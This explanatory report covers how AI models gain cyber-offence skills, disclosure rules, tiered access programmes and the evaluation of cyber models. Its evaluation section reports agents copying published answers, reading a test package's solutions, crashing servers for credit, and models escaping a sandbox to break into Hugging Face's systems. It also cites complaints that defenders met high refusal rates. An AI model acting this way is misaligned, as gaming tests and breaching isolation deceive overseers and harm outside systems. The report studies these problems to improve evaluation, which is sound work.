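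OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a new version trained further on specialised tasks such as developing exploits. The comparison helps show how much this training adds, because one model is built on the other and so their size and pretraining can't explain a difference between them.

GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on *ExploitGym* and on a test of finding new, serious flaws in open-source projects. It did worse on a test that combines finding vulnerabilities with writing reports, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench with the usual limit of 300 turns, although the gap narrowed at 600.

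OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer requests, so some of its gains may reflect fewer refusals more than greater skill. But Sol still won on ExploitBench, so refusals can't have held it back very much there. Specialised training seems to improve a strong general model, but much less consistently than it improved the weaker model in *CyberFactory*.

If the holders of exercises restricted access to them, many students would lose material they learn from, and small teams that build defensive models would lose training data. A large developer could replace the exercises fairly easily by generating new ones automatically, as the Qwen Team did with planted bugs. Controls on existing collections would therefore slow small groups more than large companies.

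Records made by the strongest models are harder to replace, because only someone with access to such a model can produce them. OpenAegis was trained on records made by GLM 5.2, another company's model. A developer that limits who can use its best model for exploit work also limits who can collect this kind of training data.

### Disclosure rules in Europe and the United States

Disclosure about training data could let outsiders check some of the claims on which the case for restrictions depends. It doesn't restrict any data and places almost no burden on defenders. Developers would have to provide it, and governments can require them to.

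The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In July 2025, the European Commission released a template for the summary, which covers the types of data and their approximate size, the names of large public datasets, and the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to enforce the duty in August 2026.

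These summaries are unlikely to help anyone assess a model's offensive skill. The EU designed them mainly to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data. A provider can name GitHub as a source without stating how many exploits it collected there, or whether it kept any compiled programs. The Act also requires more detailed technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request in confidence. That documentation seems a better place for an inventory of security data, because attackers could use a detailed public list to find the most useful sources.

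California has a similar law, in force since January 2026, that requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their training datasets. It doesn't require them to mention exploits either. Companies tend to say little beyond what the law requires. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

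The EU addresses cyber misuse separately, through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists cyber offence, including automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The chapter gives filtering training data and limiting access to vetted users as examples of safeguards, but signatories choose which to use, so the Code doesn't oblige anyone to filter cyber data.

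The United States has voluntary guidance instead of a comparable rule. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025, with added material on cyber misuse. It advises developers to estimate how a model could be misused before they release it, and to match their safeguards to the risk. No final version seems to have followed.

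### Tiers for hazardous data

Biologists have gone further towards controlling access to data. In early 2026, a group of researchers proposed Biosecurity Data Levels in *Science*, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open, but scientists would need approval to use the small part that could most help a model design dangerous pathogens.

No published proposal seems to extend such levels to cyber data. They would be harder to apply there because hazardous biological data often comes from a limited number of specialised laboratories, whereas anyone with a computer can find a flaw and write an exploit.

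Some security companies already share sensitive information in tiers, for reasons unrelated to AI. Since 2008, Microsoft has given vetted security firms details of flaws shortly before it releases the fixes, so that their products can detect attacks sooner. In 2025 it stopped giving some Chinese firms exploit code after attacks on its SharePoint software raised suspicions of a leak. A scheme like this can protect information for a few days or weeks, but a tier for training data would have to protect it for years.

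Developers could also build tiered access into the model itself. With GRAM's detachable modules, vetted defenders could in principle use the cyber module while the public used the model without it. But the method is far from ready for this, since Roland and colleagues tested it only on small models.

### Restricting access to the model

AI companies have mostly chosen to restrict who can use their models' cyber skills. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work because the ability to find and fix a flaw can also help someone exploit it, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. OpenAI began a similar programme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a programmer or an intruder, so the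 company considers who is asking as well as the request.

The table shows the main tiers in early December 2026, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help page for its programme, Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | individuals and organisations | incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws |
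| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users | authorised penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organisations, up to 25 users | authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | individuals and organisations | code review, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organisations | advanced security tests, vulnerability research |

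The requirements become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government identity document and must describe their security work. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must also have background checks, device controls and proof of its experience. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in all three tiers.

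OpenAI's tiers also determine which models a defender can use. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and some later models, but OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. Customers need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of customers would get it at first, because of concerns about misuse.

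The difference between tiers can be large. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced work such as developing chains of exploits. Sol completed 1.5 percent with its usual safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue is meant for other kinds of work and gives little help to an independent researcher who needs to build an exploit, and individuals can't apply for Red.

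The great advantage of access limits over data filters is that defenders can still use the model's cyber skills. The company can also withdraw access from someone who misuses it. But access limits work only while the company controls the model, so they don't work once people have downloaded it. OpenAI wrote in February that many capable cyber models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and treated this as a reason to equip defenders first.

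Governments can also restrict access. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that US export controls affected both models before they returned in July 2026.

Defenders have complained about the result. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them ran into high refusal rates on leading models from several companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out another objection, that a few companies now influence which defenders get the best tools. Established firms can supply certificates and old test reports much more easily than new ones.

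Vetting also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but says the latter currently takes longer because of high demand. Two days is a long time during an attack, so defenders evidently need to apply before they have an emergency. thezvi was surprised that Hugging Face, as he understood the reports, had tried to respond to a security incident with the ordinary commercial version of Claude when it could have applied for an exemption.

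The restrictions have become somewhat more selective. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust. Business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities and tracks the fixes, without joining the verification programme. This gives them much of the defensive benefit without open-ended use of the model.

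### Why source code is allowed and binaries are blocked

Anthropic's restrictions on Opus 5 are more specific. They let anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code but block penetration testing, exploit generation, and vulnerability searches in binaries. Fable 5 had blocked both kinds of search, and Anthropic later allowed source-code searches for everyone in Fable 5.1 as well.

Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, argues that programmers look for bugs in source code as a normal part of development, so blocking this would leave more flaws in new software. It calls searching compiled programs for bugs "more commonly an offensive technique", although it accepts that some people have innocent reasons for doing so. Partly because of this change, Anthropic expected the safeguards to intervene about 85 percent less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.

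A developer probably couldn't draw the same line with training data, because a model that can use a decompiler may not need compiled code in its corpus. Unlike a corpus filter, a safeguard can also respond to what the user is asking for.

The line most hinders defenders who have only the binary. A hospital that wants to check the software in a medical device, or a company that needs to audit a program it has bought, may be affected because neither usually has the source. These checks matter because attackers often exploit flaws in closed-source products. Vendors are unaffected, since they can scan their own source. thezvi notes that the line favours those who share only compiled programs. Outsiders can use the model to search open-source software for flaws, whether to fix or exploit them, but they need special permission to examine a closed product.

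Having the source code is also weak evidence of good intentions, since anyone can download an open-source project. Anthropic's argument is about how common each technique is among attackers, but the company gives no figures. The argument may still be right on average. Most programmers never search a binary for vulnerabilities, so blocking such searches inconveniences relatively few people.

Vetted access offsets some of the harm that restrictions do to legitimate security work. Anthropic says its verification programme can lift the blocks on vulnerability research. OpenAI's programme has explicitly covered binaries since April 2026, when the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the model can help security professionals analyse compiled software, and OpenAI planned to extend the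 programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) listed binary reverse engineering among the tasks on which vetted users of the general model GPT-5.5 would meet fewer refusals.

A defender who has only a binary can therefore often get help, but must first prove who they are, while a programmer with source code doesn't have to. Anthropic could test whether this is fair by publishing what share of the people it blocked from searching binaries later passed its checks. A high share would suggest that the restriction mostly stops defenders.

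## What this means for evaluating models

Arguments about which data or models to restrict depend on test scores, but a high score doesn't always reflect skill. Most security tests use publicly known flaws, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. A useful test has to rule this out as far as possible and score different skills separately, because they may come from different data.

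### Results before and after the knowledge cutoff

The usual check for contamination is to split the test at the model's knowledge cutoff. A model that has memorised published reports or exploits should do worse on flaws that became public after that date. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for four models. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model were equally good at both groups.

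| Model | Older flaws reproduced | Newer flaws reproduced | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 | 0.77 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had little effect. But the groups of newer flaws are small, so GPT-4.1's results are consistent with anything from no advantage on older flaws to an advantage of about eight percentage points, which would be most of its success rate.

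CyberGym also has a harder setting in which the model gets no description of the flaw, and memory should help most there. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5 percent of the flaws in this setting, and the same share of the newer ones (five of 142). Five successes are too few to show whether the model relied on memory, but the equal rates give no sign that it did.

Not all tests find that the cutoff matters. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) had agents reproduce 58 older and 42 newer Linux kernel flaws, and found that the cutoff had no effect. It first checked that flaws that depend on exact timing, which are harder to reproduce, were about equally common in both groups. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests the stages of an attack separately, also found no consistent advantage on older flaws.

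*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro repaired older kernel crashes better than newer ones. Its advantage on the older crashes was 6.85 percent in resolving them and 22.73 percent in writing patches nearly the same as the developers' own. The type of task may explain this gap, because the developers' fix becomes part of the public source code and a model can easily have trained on the exact answer. An input that triggers a flaw is less likely to be in a code corpus.

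Even a large gap can be misleading. Suppose a test has 1,000 flaws from before a model's cutoff and 200 from after it, and that more of the newer ones are hard. These figures are invented:

| | Older flaws solved | Newer flaws solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 of 800 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Hard | 20 of 200 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| All | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |

The overall gap is 16 points, far too large to be due to chance. But when easy and hard flaws are compared separately, the model does exactly as well in both periods, so there is no evidence that it remembered anything. An evaluator who couldn't sort the flaws by difficulty could test an older model whose training ended before any of them became public. If that model also did worse on the newer flaws, difficulty would be the likely explanation.

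If the gap remained among flaws of equal difficulty, it would be good evidence that the model had learned something specific about the older ones. It wouldn't show whether the model had learned this from a report, a patch or an exploit, or where it got the skill to solve the 52 newer flaws. Those solutions might all depend on techniques from security articles, so security data could have been important even if there were no gap.

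*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) warns against this kind of pooled comparison in its own results. The 16 newer cases in each setting came from different agents and models working on the same three flaws.

CyberGym can't support the comparison for the latest models. Its newest flaws date from April 2025, and the training data of Claude Opus 5 runs to May 2026, so every flaw in the test predates the end of that data. A test needs a steady supply of new flaws to remain useful for this comparison.

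### Private and newly built tests

Live hacking contests provide new tasks because their exercises haven't been published yet. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered agents in five of these contests. The agents shared one team account to avoid distorting the rankings, and an intermediary program kept each agent's progress separate. The agents solved 6.3 percent of the live exercises, compared with 14.4 percent of a reused public set. The live exercises may simply have been harder, and the models, such as GPT-4.1, are now old.

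The same project has stronger evidence of a different problem, which is that agents can look up answers during the test. When the team gave one agent web search, its success rate on the public set rose from 12.59 to 24.07 percent. The logs contained 71 attempts to use published answers, and in 63 of these the agent copied the hidden string directly. In one case, it installed the test's own software package and read the answer there.

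Irregular keeps its expert-written tasks private so that models can't recall published answers. It notes that top scores on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025. Recall could explain part of that rise, but scores on Irregular's hardest private tasks also rose steeply during 2025, so much of the improvement was probably real. However, outsiders can't inspect private tasks or check the grading, and experts have to write any new tasks.

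*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that keeping a test private stops a model from training on the tasks themselves. But the model may still have read the documents that the test writers worked from, or practised on very similar tasks. This is a particular risk in cybersecurity, where test writers often start from a published flaw.

Evaluators also need to read the logs, because a model can get credit without doing the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In at least 4.8 percent of the logs from the center's internal version of CVE-Bench, the model succeeded by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. In at least 0.3 percent of the Cybench logs, the model succeeded by finding answers online. AISI reviews logs by hand for all the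 capability results it publishes.

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on *ExploitGym* escaped from an environment without direct internet access and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the test's solutions. Evaluators therefore need strict isolation and monitoring to protect other people's systems as well as the validity of the score. But isolation can make a test less realistic. AISI allowed internet access in one evaluation because a human attacker would have it. Where it is safe, evaluators could test a model with and without internet access and report both results.

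### Separate scores for separate skills

A single cyber score hides the differences in skill that matter most for questions about training data. Opus 5, for instance, finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but builds far fewer exploits. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) covers finding, triggering and fixing flaws, using 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects. If a model trained without some kind of data did worse at only one of these steps, evaluators would learn much more about the effect of that data than they would from a slightly lower average.

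Evaluations also need separate scores for finding flaws in source code and in binaries, preferably the same flaws. Anthropic separates the two when it tests Opus 5's safeguards, because it allows the model to search source code for flaws but blocks it from searching binaries. None of the capability scores in the model's system card separates them, so readers can't tell how good the model is at the task Anthropic blocks.

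Evaluations on binaries should vary the tools while keeping the task the same. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) varies the disassembler and whether the agent has symbols, which supply function names and similar labels. The agent gets no hint about where to look or what kind of flaw to look for.

Testing a model without a decompiler would show whether it can read machine code itself, and so whether compiled code in its training data is a plausible cause of its skill. The result with good tools matters more for judging risk, because attackers have those tools.

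### Several limits on effort

Most tests limit how many tokens, steps or hours a model can use, and a low limit can make a capable model look weak. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models solved about 8 percent of its security tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens meant they could complete, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that would take a person 14 hours, up from roughly two. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

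Newer models gain more from a higher limit, so a low one can hide differences between models, including those due to training data. The limit also affects estimates of progress. AISI used the 2.5 million limit to estimate that cyber capability doubles every 4.7 months, but for models from the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million. The close match between AISI's rate and METR's rate for general software work therefore depends partly on the limit AISI chose, which makes it weaker evidence that cyber skill follows general coding skill.

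Higher limits are affordable for a single attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from repeating many tasks many times. Irregular suggests using

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

to choose a limit. This cost should fall at first as a higher limit lets more attempts succeed, then rise when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already failed.

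Allowing a model more tool calls doesn't always help much. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* selected five Windows tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed and allowed it up to 600 tool calls on each. It solved one, after 317 calls. A test should therefore report results at several limits to show whether the score was still rising when it stopped. Angulo and colleagues found that only 13 percent of 41 documents about model evaluations reported the limits at all, though their two reviewers disagreed often enough that this figure is rough.

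### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. CyberGym became saturated in about a year. The best result Wang and colleagues report is 22.0 percent, from GPT-5 with high reasoning effort on a sample of 300 tasks. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent in 2026, and in July Anthropic dropped the test from Opus 5's system card as saturated. The highest achievable score may be a little below 100 percent, because a manual check of 300 tasks found that about 4 percent didn't meet the standard for an informative description of the flaw.

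Saturation can make training data look less important than it is. If a developer removed some security data from a very strong model's training data and the score stayed near the maximum, the removed data might still matter for harder tasks. AISI has the same problem with its set of shorter tasks, the longest of which would take a person 12 hours. AISI writes that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed almost every time on the longest ones, so the set can't show how much longer a task they could handle.

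Developers need harder tests, but older ones such as CyberGym are still worth running on weaker models, because the small models in most data experiments score far below its maximum. Claude Sonnet 5's unexplained drop on CyberGym is also one of the few hints that a change in training may have removed a particular cyber skill, and nobody outside Anthropic would know about the drop without that test. Giving partial credit, as ExploitBench does, can also keep a test useful for longer.

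### Open-weight models after release

People who download an open-weight model can train it further on security data that the developer left out. In *CyberFactory*, further training nearly doubled an open model's score on CyberGym, a gain that testing the model at release would have missed.

Two open models with the same low score can therefore carry different risks. One may lack the general ability to complete a long technical task, which is expensive to add. The other may program very well but refuse the task or lack some specialised knowledge, and its users might remove the refusals or add the knowledge much more cheaply. A model trained on filtered data could well be like the second, so its score at release is especially likely to understate the risk.

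Developers should measure what an open-weight model can do after further training before they release it, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in its worst-case study. They can do this on secure systems and publish the scores without the method. They should also disclose roughly how much effort they put in, because a larger attempt might succeed where a small one failed. Comparing the result with open models already available would show how much capability the release adds.

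Even this result will become outdated as tools improve, higher limits on effort get cheaper, and stronger models produce records that others can train on. AISI puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so much can change while people are still using a model. Someone would need to retest the most popular open models regularly, and a government institute seems better placed to do this than a developer that has moved on to its next model.

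### What developers could disclose

Good tests can show what a model can do, but outsiders also need to know how it performed before and after the developer added particular data. Matched checkpoints would help most. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. From one checkpoint, a developer could train one copy on security exercises and another on the same amount of ordinary programming exercises, then publish both sets of scores. This would supply the comparison that *CyberFactory* lacks, and the developer wouldn't have to train a large model from scratch twice.

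Anthropic already generally tests several snapshots of a model during training when it assesses the most serious risks, but the system card for Opus 5 mostly reports results for the last snapshot.

Testing a model after each stage of training would show when a skill appears. If exploitation improved mainly during reinforcement learning, that stage would look more important than pretraining on code, although the pretraining might still be what made the reinforcement learning work. A model that has only finished pretraining is poor at using tools, so its score may understate its capability. Developers could make the comparison fairer by giving every checkpoint the same short training as an agent before the test.

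Scores also need to be published with a description of the training data. A developer could state whether it deliberately included security articles, exploit code, labelled vulnerabilities, compiled programs or hacking exercises, and roughly how much of each. If Anthropic disclosed even the approximate number of security exercises, that would help settle whether Mythos 5 was trained on more of them than Opus 5.

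These disclosures create a security risk, because other people can learn what to collect from a result showing that one kind of data greatly improves exploitation. Large developers can run such experiments themselves, so small groups that train open models would probably learn the most. Published research already shows that security exercises can work, so disclosing broad categories would add little. Exact mixtures, dataset names and rankings of individual exercises would be much more useful to these groups. Releasing the checkpoints would be riskier still, since an early one may have no safeguards.

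The best balance is probably to publish broad categories and scores for each stage, and to show the details only to outside evaluators who agree to keep them confidential. They could then check whether the published summary is accurate. Developers have even less reason to withhold a finding that some kind of data made no difference. If leaving out compiled code had no effect on exploitation, for example, that result would be of little use to attackers and could save other developers from a pointless restriction.
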